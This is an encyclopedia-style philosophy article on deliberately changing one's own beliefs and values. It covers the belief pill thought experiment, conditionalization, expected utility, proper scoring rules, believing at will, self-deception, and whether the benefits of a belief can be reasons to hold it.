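# Deliberately Changing One's Own Beliefs and Values

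## What is it to change one's own mind on purpose?

Epistemic self-modification is acting in order to change one's own beliefs, values, or way of forming beliefs. Unlike the everyday case of changing one's mind by finding things out, it is puzzling when a person wants a belief for the effects of having it and takes steps to acquire it whether or not it is true. Such cases remain unsettled in both epistemology (the study of knowledge and reasonable belief) and decision theory (the study of rational choice).

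In one thought experiment, a patient has an illness from which one person in ten recovers. She can take a pill that will make her certain she will recover, and that certainty will raise her chance to three in ten. The case goes back to the philosopher Roderick Firth, who described a man, John Doe, whose deep conviction that he would survive a usually fatal illness might contribute to his survival, or at least cheer his last days and make them easier for the people near him. The figures of 10% and 30% come from Lee (2024), *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism*. Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, uses lower figures, about 5% without the belief and about 20% with it, and points out that the benefit of believing is not by itself evidence that the patient will live. The pill is imaginary, but it is a useful example because it produces a belief without producing any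 evidence.

### Learning and causing oneself to believe

Someone who thinks the drive to the airport takes forty-five minutes, and then learns she must leave at rush hour, will think again, and her belief will change as she does. In *Controlling Attitudes*, Hieronymi (2004) calls this evaluative control. The person settles a question about the world, how long the drive will take, and in doing so forms the new belief. Managerial control is the kind people have over cars and coffee cups, when they act on an object to make it the way they want. Hieronymi argues that people can also control their own beliefs this way.

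A person can manage her beliefs without deceiving herself. In one of Hieronymi's examples, a person cannot sleep because she is worried about whether her friends got home through a storm. She wants to believe that they are safe so that she can sleep, so she phones them. Her wish for sleep is a good reason to call, but it doesn't influence what she concludes from the call. If nobody answers, she will be more worried than before. In another example, a person wants to believe that the lights are on in her office, so she gets up and turns them on. She has made sure in advance that she will hold the belief, but it is still true, and she can see that the lights are on.

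The pill differs from both. The patient chooses the belief beforehand, as the person at the light switch does, but she does not make it true (seven times in ten it will be false), and she has no evidence to offer if someone asks why she expects to live. Philosophers often add that such a pill makes the patient forget how she came to hold the belief. Otherwise she would remember taking the pill, which would give her an excellent reason to doubt her confidence.

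### Beliefs, policies and final values

The pill changes a single belief. A different drug might leave the patient's present beliefs alone but make her read every unclear scan from now on as good news. That drug would change her belief-forming policy, the rule that says what to believe for each body of evidence she might get. The formal counterpart in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) is an updating plan, which pairs each thing the agent might learn with the beliefs she would then hold. Assessing a policy means considering all the evidence that might arrive, including scans that never come, because a policy that does well after a good scan may do very badly after a bad one.

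An agent may also change a final value, something she wants for its own sake. If the patient wants chemotherapy only because she wants to live, and then learns that it does nothing for her kind of tumour, she will stop wanting it, but her final values will not have changed. They would change if a drug made her indifferent to whether she lived. Changes to final values are the hardest to assess. She can judge the first pill by how well it serves her wish to live, but the drug that makes her indifferent would remove the wish she was using as her standard.

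### Fit with the evidence and good results

One can judge any of these changes by whether the resulting state of mind fits the evidence or by whether its results are good. The two standards usually agree, since people who believe what the evidence supports tend to get what they want. They disagree in the patient's case. Before she takes the pill, her evidence supports a one-in-ten chance of recovery. After she takes it, for anyone who knows what the pill does, the evidence supports a three-in-ten chance. It never supports certainty, but the pill triples her chance of living, which is a very good result.

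Lee describes the conflict as one between two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality aims at having true beliefs and avoiding false ones, while practical rationality aims at bringing about what is desired or desirable. The patient practically ought to make herself believe that she will recover, but epistemically ought not to. Lee accepts that the evidence bears on the belief and the benefit only on the act of swallowing the pill. This distinction might seem to remove the conflict, but Lee thinks the conflict remains because swallowing the pill is exactly what makes her violate the epistemic demand. Whether the benefit could also be a reason for the belief itself is a separate and much older dispute.

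The standard of good results is broader than the example suggests, because true beliefs can be among the results. A researcher whose unfounded confidence keeps her working on a problem for ten years may end up knowing far more than a colleague who gave up for sensible reasons. Her confidence did not fit her evidence, but it benefited her knowledge as well as her career or comfort.

### Credence and conditionalization

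Saying how far apart the standards are in a given case requires numbers. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. In the standard theory, credences follow the rules of probability, so the same person has a credence of 0.2 in no rain.

Conditionalization is the usual rule for changing credences in response to evidence. On learning E, one sets one's credence in a hypothesis H to one's earlier credence in H given E, which is the earlier credence in both H and E divided by the earlier credence in E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as first reducing to zero one's credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scaling up the remaining credences by the same factor so that they add up to 1.

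A medical test illustrates the rule. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* describes a disease that one person in a thousand has and a test that is right 99% of the time, whether or not the person tested has the disease. Before the test, a person with no other information should divide her credence among four possibilities as shown in the middle column.

| Possibility | Before the test | After a positive result |
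|---|---|---|
| Ill, test positive | 0.00099 | 0.09 |
| Ill, test negative | 0.00001 | 0 |
| Healthy, test positive | 0.00999 | 0.91 |
| Healthy, test negative | 0.98901 | 0 |

A positive result rules out the two rows with a negative test. The other two add up to 0.01098, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Her credence that she is ill rises from 0.001 to about 0.09, so she is still probably healthy. In a group of 100,000 people, 99 ill people and 999 healthy people would test positive. Many people expect the probability of illness to be far higher, and *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* cites work by Eddy on breast cancer screening in which even physicians often failed to combine such numbers correctly. Conditionalization is a norm for belief and often fails to describe what people actually do.

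Conditionalization is also a belief-forming policy. It gives a credence of 0.09 after a positive result and about 0.00001 after a negative one. A person could in principle follow another policy, such as staying at 0.001 whatever the test shows. We can work out mathematically whether an agent should expect conditionalization to do better than its rivals, though the answer depends on some assumptions.

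If the pill raises the patient's credence in recovery to 1, her credence in every possibility in which she dies is zero, and rescaling cannot change a zero. As long as she conditionalizes, no later scan result that she had thought possible can lower her credence in recovery. Suppose instead that a weaker pill left her at 0.9, and she then had a scan result twenty times as common among patients who die as among those who recover. Her credence would drop to about 0.31. So a pill that produces complete certainty changes one belief and, in effect, how she responds to everything she later learns about it.

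### Expected utility

Decision theorists measure how good a result is for an agent by its utility, a number that reflects how strongly she prefers it to the alternatives. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability if she takes the option. On the standard view, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

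Suppose the patient values recovery at 100 and an ordinary death at 0. The pill has a drawback, since a woman certain that she will live writes no will and says no goodbyes, and she values dying in that state at −10. Without the pill, her expected utility is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. With it, her expected utility is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−10) = 23, so she should take it. If she instead values an unprepared death at −30, the pill's expected utility is 30 − 21 = 9, and she should refuse it. She ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, but the distances between them differ. A ranking alone is therefore not enough to settle a decision under uncertainty, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates with a choice about taking an umbrella.

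These sums use the probabilities that the patient accepts before she takes the pill. Afterwards she would put her chance of recovery at 1 and see no risk of dying unprepared. Anyone who applies expected utility to a change in the agent's own mind therefore has to choose between the earlier self's estimates and the later self's. The natural choice is the earlier self's, because that is the self who has to decide.

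### Accuracy and the squared-error penalty

The same method works for an agent who cares only about being right. If a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, a credence is more accurate the closer it is to the claim's value. The most common way to score accuracy is the squared-error penalty, also called the Brier score, which is the square of the distance between the credence and that value. Lower is better. A credence of 0.7 in rain gets a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. For an agent with many credences, philosophers add up the penalties or, as *Accuracy and the Imps* does, average them.

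Could such an agent gain by swapping her credence for a different one? Let her credence in rain be 0.7. She thinks it 70% likely that she will pay the penalty for a truth and 30% likely that she will pay the penalty for a falsehood, so from keeping 0.7 she expects

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If she moved to 0.9 the penalties would be 0.01 and 0.81, and by her present lights she would expect

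0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

Given her present credence, she expects this move, like any other, to increase her penalty. If that credence is p, the expected penalty for holding x instead is p(1 − p) + (x − p)². The first term doesn't depend on x. The second is the square of the distance she moves, here 0.2² = 0.04, and is zero only if she doesn't move.

A measure of accuracy with this property is strictly proper, which means that anyone who uses it expects her own probabilities to score better than any alternative. Pérez Carballo calls the same requirement immodesty in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*. Statisticians use strictly proper measures, or scoring rules, to encourage honest forecasts. In *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, Dawid and Musio (2014) imagine a forecaster who must announce probabilities and is penalized according to the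 outcome. Under a strictly proper rule, she can minimize her expected penalty only by announcing the probabilities she actually holds. Such a rule also gives a person no motive to tamper with her own credences.

Not every plausible measure has this property. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, without the square, the agent at 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 from staying put and only 0.3 from jumping to complete certainty. She would then have a motive to make herself certain of rain with no new evidence. Most philosophers in this area take that as a reason to reject the plain distance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James M. Joyce argued in 2009 that any set of credences that obeys the laws of probability is the only rational response to some body of evidence. If a measure let someone with those credences regard another set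 as equally good, he argued, it would permit her to abandon her own for no reason. Alan Hájek has criticized the argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it. Either way, the stability of the agent at 0.7 is partly built into the measure, since the argument for strict propriety starts from the idea that a rational credence should not give its holder a reason to replace it.

The calculation also assumes that the weather does not depend on what she believes about it, whereas the patient's recovery does depend on her belief. If she refuses the pill and keeps a credence of 0.1, she expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she takes it, she will have a credence of 1 in a recovery that has a 30% chance of happening, and the expected penalty is 0.7. The pill is therefore much worse for her accuracy, although it is her best option for survival. But when a belief can alter the facts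 it is about, or alter what else the agent comes to believe, strict propriety no longer guarantees that keeping one's current credence minimizes the expected penalty.

Can a person change her own beliefs and values on purpose, and are the benefits of a belief ever reasons to hold it? If accuracy is the goal, should she accept one false belief for the sake of many true ones, and would she ever expect to be more accurate by giving up conditionalization? If she is changing her final values, should she decide by her present values or her future ones? Some of these changes may be wrong even when they are rational, because of what they do to her or to the people who depend on her judgement.

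## Can an agent change its own beliefs, and by what means?

The patient's pill is hypothetical. Without one, the simplest way for a person to acquire a belief she wants for its effects would be to decide to hold it. Doxastic voluntarism (from the Greek *doxa*, opinion) is the thesis that people can believe at least some things at will. Most philosophers who write about it think it is false, though nearly all of them accept that people can bring about beliefs in themselves by slower means.

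### Believing at will

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) follows the epistemologist William Alston in distinguishing several degrees of control. A person has direct control over picturing a pink elephant, because she can do it just by deciding to. Her control over the lights in a room is also immediate, but it depends on the wiring. She has only long-range control over being fit enough for a marathon, because that takes months of separate actions. Influence is weaker still, as when someone spends time with relatives whose politics differ from hers and her own views drift without her having planned it. The dispute about voluntarism mostly concerns direct control over belief.

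In *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, Bennett proposes testing whether someone offered an inducement to believe something can respond as she would to an offer of money for raising her arm. The inducement must not also be evidence for the belief. For example, if a man thinks Bennett incapable of making threats, and Bennett threatens to kick his shins unless he changes his mind, he may well change it at once, but only because the threat itself shows he was wrong. The inducement also must not work by getting the person to do something else first, such as visiting a hypnotist.

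Alston imagined being offered $500 million to believe, right now, that the United States is still a British colony. He thought he couldn't do it and doubted that anyone could. In *Thought Control*, Bayne recalls offering students a million pounds to believe something absurd, such as that sheep eat meat or that they could fly, and he has never had to pay. These offers appeal to introspection and are not controlled experiments, and they all concern claims that the audience knows to be false. Sharon Ryan has also questioned what they prove. A driver who sees a mother and child on the road could not bring herself to run them over for a million dollars, yet she still drives past them freely. Similarly, a person who can't adopt a belief for money may just have overwhelming reasons against it.

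The experiments that the Encyclopedia reviews measure what people think about control over belief, not the control itself. Turri, Rose and Buckwalter gave non-philosophers short stories about people forming beliefs, and most participants agreed that the characters could choose what to believe. Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt then found that participants call a belief chosen even when the character plainly reached it by indirect means, so we can learn little from their agreement about believing something simply by deciding to. PsyPost's *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs than they themselves are* (2020) describes seven studies, with more than 3,500 participants, in which Corey Cusimano and colleagues found this difference. It may arise because people know much more about their own evidence and reasoning than about other people's. The result fits what Alston found by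 introspection, but people can be wrong about their own abilities. A direct test would pay only some participants to change a belief, and would need a measure of the belief that did not reward pretending.

### Williams's argument

Alston thought that humans are psychologically unable to believe at will. In "Deciding to Believe," an essay in *Problems of the Self*, Williams makes the stronger claim that nobody could have this ability, because of what belief is. He compares belief with blushing. A man can make himself blush by thinking of an embarrassing scene, but perhaps nobody can blush directly, in the way people hold their breath. That would only be a fact about human bodies. David Hume thought our inability to believe at will was a fact of this kind.

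He starts his argument from the slogan that beliefs aim at truth. He means, in part, that to believe a claim is to take it to be true.

1. Someone who could acquire beliefs at will could acquire them whether or not they were true, and she would know this.
2. Suppose that she does it in full awareness. Afterwards she must take the claim to be true, or else her new state isn't a belief.
3. But she also knows that she produced the state by deciding to, whatever the truth was. She can't know this about it and still regard it as a belief of hers.
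4. So every time she succeeded, she would have to be unaware that she had.
5. A person who can do something at will must know that she can, and nobody could know this about a feat if she had to think, of each success, that it never took place.

Without the pill, the patient might try to simply decide to be certain that she will recover. The next time she wondered whether to write a will, she would look for a reason to expect recovery and find only her decision and the figure of one in ten.

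Williams also argues from perception. People often come to believe something because it is true and their senses are working. A state that a person could produce at will would have no regular connection with her surroundings, so he thinks it would not be a belief about them.

Many philosophers accept the slogan but reject the argument. Bennett attacks the fifth step with a story about the people of Credam, who can occasionally will themselves into a belief. They can do this only when they already see some evidence on both sides, and they then forget how they got the belief. If a neighbour tells a Credamite what he did, the Credamite usually loses the belief and then remembers willing it, though he sometimes disbelieves the neighbour instead. Each Credamite therefore knows that he sometimes believes at will, but he can never point to a present example. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011),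 a set of Harvard course notes, compares this with forgetting, since people know that they can forget things but can't name a fact they have currently forgotten. The notes also give the reply that forgetting isn't an action, and that people may know what they can do only through knowingly doing it.

A more damaging objection of Bennett's is that the argument would also rule out beliefs produced by hypnosis, which Williams allows. The third step depends on the person knowing that truth had nothing to do with how she got the belief, and she would know the same after being hypnotized. As for perception, Bennett agrees that most beliefs must come from the senses if the concept of belief is to have any use. But a few that don't could still count as beliefs because of how they combine with a person's desires and other beliefs to guide what she does.

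Barbara Winters drew a more modest conclusion from the same considerations. She held that nobody can believe something while also believing that the belief began, and continues, in a way unconnected with its truth. This allows for a belief that began as a decision but now rests on evidence.

Pamela Hieronymi argues that to believe the patient will recover is to have settled the question whether she will. A reward for believing it bears only on whether the belief would be good to have, which doesn't settle whether she will recover. Kieran Setiya objected that by this reasoning nobody could voluntarily intend to form a belief either, and Hieronymi accepted the consequence. Her argument does not depend on memory or self-knowledge, and it explains Alston's failure to earn his $500 million better than Williams's does, since forgetting the offer afterwards would not help Alston. But it applies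 only to believing for practical reasons, which is not what some recent defenders of voluntarism have in mind.

### Where there may be room for choice

Roeber, in *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, describes a family walking across a meadow towards a brownish object in a tree, which the daughter thinks is a bird and the son thinks is rubbish. The parent ought to suspend judgement until they are close enough to see more, and eventually the object flies away. Roeber thinks that if the evidence improves slowly enough in between, there may be a point at which it supports believing the object is a bird and suspending judgement equally well. A person who thought she was at that point, and felt no compulsion either way, could settle the matter by affirming to herself that it is a bird. This works if such an inner judgement is already a belief, as Roeber holds. Nishi Shah and David Velleman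 hold that a judgement at most causes a belief, and may fail to do so.

Nickel (2010), in *Voluntary Belief on a Reasonable Basis*, also finds a choice between believing and suspending judgement where the evidence is adequate but not conclusive. Carl Ginet's example is a driver, fifty miles from home, who decides to believe that she locked the front door. Odoj (2025), in *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism*, doubts that the driver has acquired a belief, since she may only have decided to act as if the door is locked. Either way, the patient could not use this freedom, because a one-in-ten chance is far too low to put her on the borderline between suspending judgement and believing that she will live.

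Other defenders appeal to beliefs that make themselves true. In Andrew Reisner's example, a perfect mind-reading machine displays a number that depends on what Alice believes it will be. If she believes it will be *n*, the machine displays *n*/2 + 1 when *n* is zero or more, and *n*/2 − 1 when *n* is negative. If Alice expects 6, the display will be 4, and if she corrects her belief to 4, it will be 3, so she can't settle there. But if she expects 2 or −2, she will be right. Either belief would be knowledge, and only Alice selects between them. Helms, in *On What We Should Believe*, treats cases where believing something makes it true as perhaps the one exception to the rule that people can't believe at will. Joodi (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs and Doxastic Voluntarism in Contemporary Epistemology*, denies that they are an exception. Such cases would not help the patient, whose belief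 raises her chance of recovery only to 30% and so is still probably false.

Matthias Steup argues that belief is as free as action because both respond to reasons, even if the person could not have believed otherwise. In *A defense of back-end doxastic voluntarism*, Soter (2024) looks at a person's control over how a belief guides her once she has it. Neither kind of freedom would let someone adopt a belief against her evidence.

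Odoj comes closer to that by asking how much evidence is enough. Four fathers hear media reports that chicken meat is dangerous for small children. Christopher accepts them and stops serving it. Andrew has an autistic child who eats only pasta with chicken, so he wants to check serious sources first. Odoj thinks both are reasonable, since a person may demand stronger evidence when more depends on the answer. Thomas is a vegetarian who resents cooking chicken, and he believes the reports immediately. Gregory dislikes cooking and relies on a quick chicken dish, so he says the reports are probably nonsense and waits for scientific proof. Thomas and Gregory have set their standards to get the answer they wanted, which Odoj calls doxastic self-deception.

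On this account, people are free because they can influence their beliefs in this way and can also catch themselves doing it. Gregory could reflect on his motives and correct his standard. The account gives him a reason to feel responsible for what he believes, but not a technique for believing what he likes, because Odoj accepts that Gregory can't knowingly bias his standard. The account is also hard for an observer to apply, since Andrew and Gregory both ask for better evidence but differ in whether they care about the truth.

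### Roundabout means

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that the possible reward for believing in God makes belief the best bet. A person can accept this argument, known as Pascal's wager, and still not believe. Pascal advised such a person to live like a believer by attending mass, taking holy water, praying, reading holy books and keeping pious company. As Bennett quotes him, this "will dull your mind and make you believe". The method requires only that she can act on a claim she does not yet believe, which people do all the time out of politeness or caution. But it takes a long time and may not work. The Encyclopedia suggests that Pascal's convert has influence but not full control over her belief, and Alston doubted that people have reliable long-range control over their beliefs at all.

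Cook's *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* (1987) combines several methods in one story. Nick, a creationist studying biology at a small fundamentalist college, wants a career in biology but doesn't want to spend it lying about what he thinks. He decides to believe in evolution and goes to Harvard for graduate training because he expects studying there to change his mind.

Nick relies first on company, because he knows that people pick up beliefs from those they admire and spend time with. He needs access to such people and enough time among them to be impressed. Choosing what to read works in much the same way. Unlike a pill, both methods may also supply good evidence, and it can be very hard, even for the person whose beliefs changed, to tell how much of the change came from arguments and how much from wanting to fit in.

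Redirecting attention changes beliefs faster. Brian Weatherson gives the example of Mark, a football fan whose team is eight goals down with fifteen minutes left. Mark won't go to the cinema in case his team recovers. When his housemates laugh at him, he stops taking a recovery seriously and comes to believe that his team will lose. Danny Frederick claims more broadly that a person can shed any belief she is aware of by raising a doubt about it, and regain it by dismissing the doubt. A lasting change requires something more like a habit. Nick expects to learn which evidence to notice and which hypotheses to use in interpreting it. The patient could think constantly about the one person in ten who recovers, but she would have to redirect her thoughts whenever anyone mentioned the other nine.

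Nick's coursework also makes him rehearse evolutionary theory by affirming it in class and using it in exams. He expects the discomfort of saying one thing while believing another to change his belief to match what he says. For this he needs a setting where he has to keep saying it. Since Nick is imaginary, his story can illustrate how the methods might work together, but not how effective they are.

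Hypnosis and drugs bypass the evidence. Bennett mentions post-hypnotic suggestion, and he says that several days of perceptual isolation followed by a barrage of propaganda can make a person believe in UFOs for a time. These methods require someone else's help, and no drug can yet instil one chosen belief.

Whether a method such as hypnosis makes sense also depends on why the person wants the belief. Williams imagines a father whose son has almost certainly drowned and who wants to believe that the boy is alive. If what he really wants is for his son to be alive, a hypnotist can't help him, and he knows it. If he wants relief from the misery of believing his son is dead, the plan makes sense, although Williams calls it deeply irrational. The plan would also be hard to contain, because the father would have to lose every other belief that strongly implies his son is dead, and then any that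 might lead him back to that thought. Williams suggests that such a project might end in paranoia.

### The paradoxes of self-deception

A father who tried to do this alone, while avoiding the evidence, would be deceiving himself. When one person deceives another, the deceiver typically knows the truth and deliberately gets the victim to believe something else. If the same person is both deceiver and victim, two paradoxes arise. In the static paradox, the father must believe that his son is dead, as the deceiver, and that his son is alive, as the victim. Van Fraassen remarks in *The Peculiar Effects of Love and Desire* that every approach to the subject soon leads back to this inconsistency. In the dynamic paradox, the father's plan fails because a lie doesn't work if the victim knows it is a lie, and here the victim knows everything the liar knows.

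Intentionalists hold that self-deceivers mislead themselves on purpose. Some say the mind is divided, and that the part that has the unwelcome belief and plans the deception is hidden from the part that is deceived. Others say the deception can take place over time. A patient with a poor memory could write a cheerful false prognosis in her diary and trust it when she read it a year later. She would never hold both beliefs at once, and she would have forgotten the plan by the time it worked. Critics reply that a mind divided this deeply looks like two people, and that the diary writer is lying to her later self.

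Deflationists deny that self-deception is much like lying to someone else. Orlandi (2020), in *Undeceiving Ourselves*, divides them into two camps. On pretence accounts, the father only talks and behaves as if he believed his son is alive. On minimalist accounts, he does believe it, because his wishes have biased how he collects and weighs evidence. He never intended to fool himself, and he need not also believe the opposite. Odoj's Gregory fits this description well. Both paradoxes disappear, but objections remain. Williams argued that a self-deceiver must know the truth, or he couldn't avoid the evidence for it. A minimalist can answer that suspecting the truth would be enough to make him avoid the evidence. Orlandi thinks that minimalism still misses the inner tension that self-deceived people feel, and proposes that they hold a belief that violates their own current standards of evidence.

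If the minimalists are right, most self-deception isn't epistemic self-modification, because the person isn't trying to change her belief. The dynamic paradox is still a problem for anyone who does try to change their own beliefs.

### Remembering how the belief arose

Jon Elster generalized Williams's point into the principle that nobody can believe something and also believe that her belief stems from a decision to believe it. David Pears similarly held that a person who sets out to persuade herself must at some point stop being aware of her motive. If they are right, any deliberate attempt to give oneself a belief requires some forgetting to succeed.

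Cook wrote Nick's story as a counterexample. Six years later Nick has his doctorate and accepts evolution. He remembers exactly why he came to Harvard, and he smiles at his younger self for thinking the evidence for evolution was weak. His standards of evidence have changed along with his belief. The young Nick would have attributed the older Nick's views to prestige and social pressure, and the older Nick explains the views he grew up with in the same way. Cook adds that the example doesn't depend on evolution being true, since a biologist with a strong enough motive could make himself a creationist by the same means.

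Nick's case refutes Elster's principle, but it is compatible with Winters's. Nick knows that his belief began with a decision, but he discounts this because he thinks good evidence now sustains the belief. He needs some present account of why the belief is likely to be true, and his slow method gave him one, whether or not it also made him justified. Pascal's convert may get something similar from her books and new friends.

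The pill provides no arguments or new standards. If the patient remembers taking it, she is like a Credamite whose neighbour has just told him what he did. If she then corrected her credence to 0.3, she might lose the benefit of certainty and fall back to one chance in ten. So she has to arrange the forgetting before she takes the pill, and make sure that her doctor and family don't remind her.

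## Can the benefits of a belief be a reason to hold it?

A better chance of living is a good reason for the patient to take the pill. Philosophers have debated since the 1870s whether such a benefit can also be a reason to hold the belief itself.

### Clifford's shipowner and James's climber

"The Ethics of Belief" (1877), by the English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford, begins with a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that was "not overwell built at the first" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2017). The owner stifles his doubts and comes to believe sincerely that the ship is safe. It sinks, and the emigrants drown. Clifford blames him for believing on such poor evidence, and thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived. He concludes that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence (quoted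 in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*, 2022). He seems to have used "evidence" to mean experience and reasoning that bear on whether the belief is true.

The story doesn't establish such a broad principle. The shipowner's belief put other people's lives at risk, so someone who judged beliefs only by their consequences would condemn it too. Testing the word "always" requires a case in which a belief goes beyond the evidence and does good.

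The American philosopher William James replied to Clifford in an 1896 lecture, *The Will to Believe*. James calls a choice between two hypotheses a genuine option when it is living, forced and momentous. A choice is living if both hypotheses have some appeal to the person choosing. James expected his audience to see some appeal in both agnosticism and Christianity, but none in theosophy or Islam. A choice is forced if she cannot avoid choosing, and momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and she can't reverse the decision later. James thought a person may let her feelings settle a genuine option when the evidence cannot. Someone who waits for proof avoids error but may miss a truth, and he saw no reason why avoiding error should always come first. He recommended waiting in science, where it usually does little harm.

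William James's best-known example comes from "The Sentiment of Rationality", an essay in *The Will to Believe*. A climber in the Alps can escape only by a leap he has never tried. If he believes he can make it, he probably will, so his belief helps make itself true. But if he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, and then fall.

The patient's confidence also helps her, but much less. The climber has no evidence about whether he can make the leap, and if he believes he can, he is probably right. The patient, however, has good evidence that she will probably die whatever she believes. James's permission covers only questions that evidence leaves open, so it doesn't clearly extend to her. Rinard thinks such a limit is arbitrary. If benefits can be reasons for belief at all, she doesn't see why they should stop being reasons when the evidence is strong.

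### Why a benefit might be the wrong sort of reason

Clifford was making a moral claim, whereas present-day evidentialists mostly make a claim about reasons, the considerations that count in favour of something. They hold that the only reasons to believe something are those that bear on whether it is true. Pragmatists hold that benefits can be reasons too, and some think benefits are the only reasons. The benefits may be moral as well as personal. A belief might even have the benefit of leading to other true beliefs, though these would still not be evidence for it.

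One argument for evidentialism is that people can't believe something just because they would gain from it, so if nobody ought to do what she can't do, the gain is no reason to believe it. Reisner (2016), in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, reports that philosophers have largely abandoned this argument because no meaning of "can" gives the result evidentialists want. If it means "can at will", evidence isn't a reason either, since nobody believes on evidence by deciding to. If it means what a person is currently psychologically able to believe, then someone who is unable to respond to evidence has no reason to respond to it. If it means what is physically possible, then people can also acquire beneficial beliefs, since hypnosis or a blow on the head could produce them.

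Newer arguments start from how people deliberate. Someone who wonders whether to believe that kale is healthier than suet thinks about kale and suet. She decides whether to believe the claim by asking whether it is true, a feature of deliberation that many philosophers call transparency. Only evidence helps her answer that question. Nishi Shah concludes that only evidence can be a reason to believe, because a reason must be able to lead a person directly to what it supports, as a premise in her deliberation. Pascal's wager can't lead someone directly to belief, but it can lead her to attend mass, which may eventually lead her to believe.

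Thomas Kelly imagines a convert who came to believe in God after accepting Pascal's wager, but who now reconsiders the wager and decides that she would be better off as an atheist. Losing the supposed reason for her belief doesn't make her stop believing. At most, she plans to get rid of the belief, perhaps by joining a community of atheists. Kelly infers that the benefit was never the basis of her belief, and so was never a reason for it.

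Reisner replies that people do sometimes reason from benefits to beliefs. A dying man may think that obliteration is too terrible to contemplate, and conclude that he will be reincarnated. Most people would call this bad reasoning, but evidentialists need to explain why it is bad without assuming that all proper reasoning about belief aims at truth, since that is what they set out to prove. The example is less damaging to the more modest claim that transparency describes how people believe when they know what they are doing. That claim seems right, because the dying man could hardly go on believing in reincarnation if he saw clearly that his horror of obliteration was his only reason for it.

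Evidentialists also compare belief with other attitudes. Suppose an evil demon will exterminate humanity unless people admire him. They have an excellent reason to want to admire him, but the threat doesn't make him admirable. A dog's sharp teeth and bad temper are reasons to fear it, but a cash prize for being afraid doesn't make the dog any more dangerous. Philosophers call considerations like the teeth the right kind of reason, because they bear on whether the attitude is correct. They call the threat and the prize the wrong kind. A belief is correct if it is true, so evidence is the right kind of reason for it and a benefit is the wrong kind.

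Shah, John Skorupski, Derek Parfit and Jonathan Way all distinguish reasons to believe something from reasons to cause oneself to believe it. On their account, the benefit gives the patient a strong reason to swallow the pill but no reason to believe that she will recover. Way supports this by pointing out that a person could not properly infer that God exists from the fact that believing in God would benefit them. Lee points out that the patient could use a better argument: she ought to promote her survival, making herself believe is the only way to do it, and so she ought to make herself believe. But that argument's conclusion is about what she should do, not whether she will recover.

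### Rinard's socks and Equal Treatment

Rinard argues that if Shah's and Kelly's tests were sound, there would be no practical reasons for action either. A woman going snowshoeing knows that wool socks will keep her feet warm. That is plainly a reason to wear them, but it doesn't lead directly to her wearing them, because she first has to form an intention, open a drawer and put them on. An hour later her feet are too hot and the reason is gone, but the socks stay on until she changes them. So comfort fails both tests as a reason to wear wool socks.

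An evidentialist could reply that comfort is really a reason for putting the socks on. But even that action requires an intention, so comfort still doesn't lead to it directly. If the evidentialist relaxes the test and requires a reason to work through an intention, evidence fails the test, because it leads people to believe things without their first intending to.

The remaining possibility is that practical reasons are reasons for intentions. Here Rinard uses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone will receive an enormous sum if she intends today to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a couple of hours, and she gets the money for intending to drink it, whether or not she does. Since she knows she will have no reason to drink it tomorrow, it is hard to see how the money could lead her directly to form the intention today.

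This is a good objection to the two tests, but it leaves at least one difference between belief and socks. The snowshoer can keep her socks on while fully aware that comfort is her only reason for wearing them, whereas the patient probably couldn't stay certain of recovery if she were fully aware that the benefit was her only reason. A pragmatist can reply that this is a fact about psychology and has no bearing on what reasons there are. Rinard thinks each side starts from an idea of what a reason is that the other rejects, and she doesn't claim to have refuted evidentialism.

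Her own view is that benefits are the only reasons for belief. Evidence usually matters, she says, because people usually benefit from having true beliefs. If a reliable friend says he will collect you from the airport in a white Toyota Camry, you have reason to believe him because you need to find the car. If an ornithologist reports that there are black swans in Australia, you have reason to believe it if you are at all curious about birds. If you had no curiosity about swans, and no true belief about them could ever help you or anyone else, the report would give you no reason to believe it. A critic could agree that you then needn't form any opinion about swans, but still think you would be making a mistake if you heard the report and concluded that all swans are white.

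In a later paper, Rinard argues that practical considerations determine whether it is rational to hold a belief, just as they do for every other state a person can be in. Her examples of such states include wearing a raincoat, playing with one's dog and belonging to a professional association. She calls this principle Equal Treatment and prefers it because it is simpler than having one account for belief and another for everything else. She also rejects the compromise that a belief can be rational in one sense and irrational in another, since two conflicting standards would give a person no guidance.

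In *Evidentialism Doesn't Make an Exception for Belief*, Singh objects to Rinard's choice of examples, which are all states that people get into by acting. If someone put a raincoat on you while you were asleep, your wearing it would be neither rational nor irrational. Belief is more like fear, hope and regret, which people don't get into by performing an action. Regret can be rational even when it does no good, as long as what the person regrets was regrettable. Singh proposes that whether any such attitude is rational depends only on considerations that bear on whether it is correct. A belief is correct if it is true, and evidence is whatever bears on its truth, so only evidence determines whether it is rational. On this view, evidentialists apply the same rule to belief as to the other attitudes.

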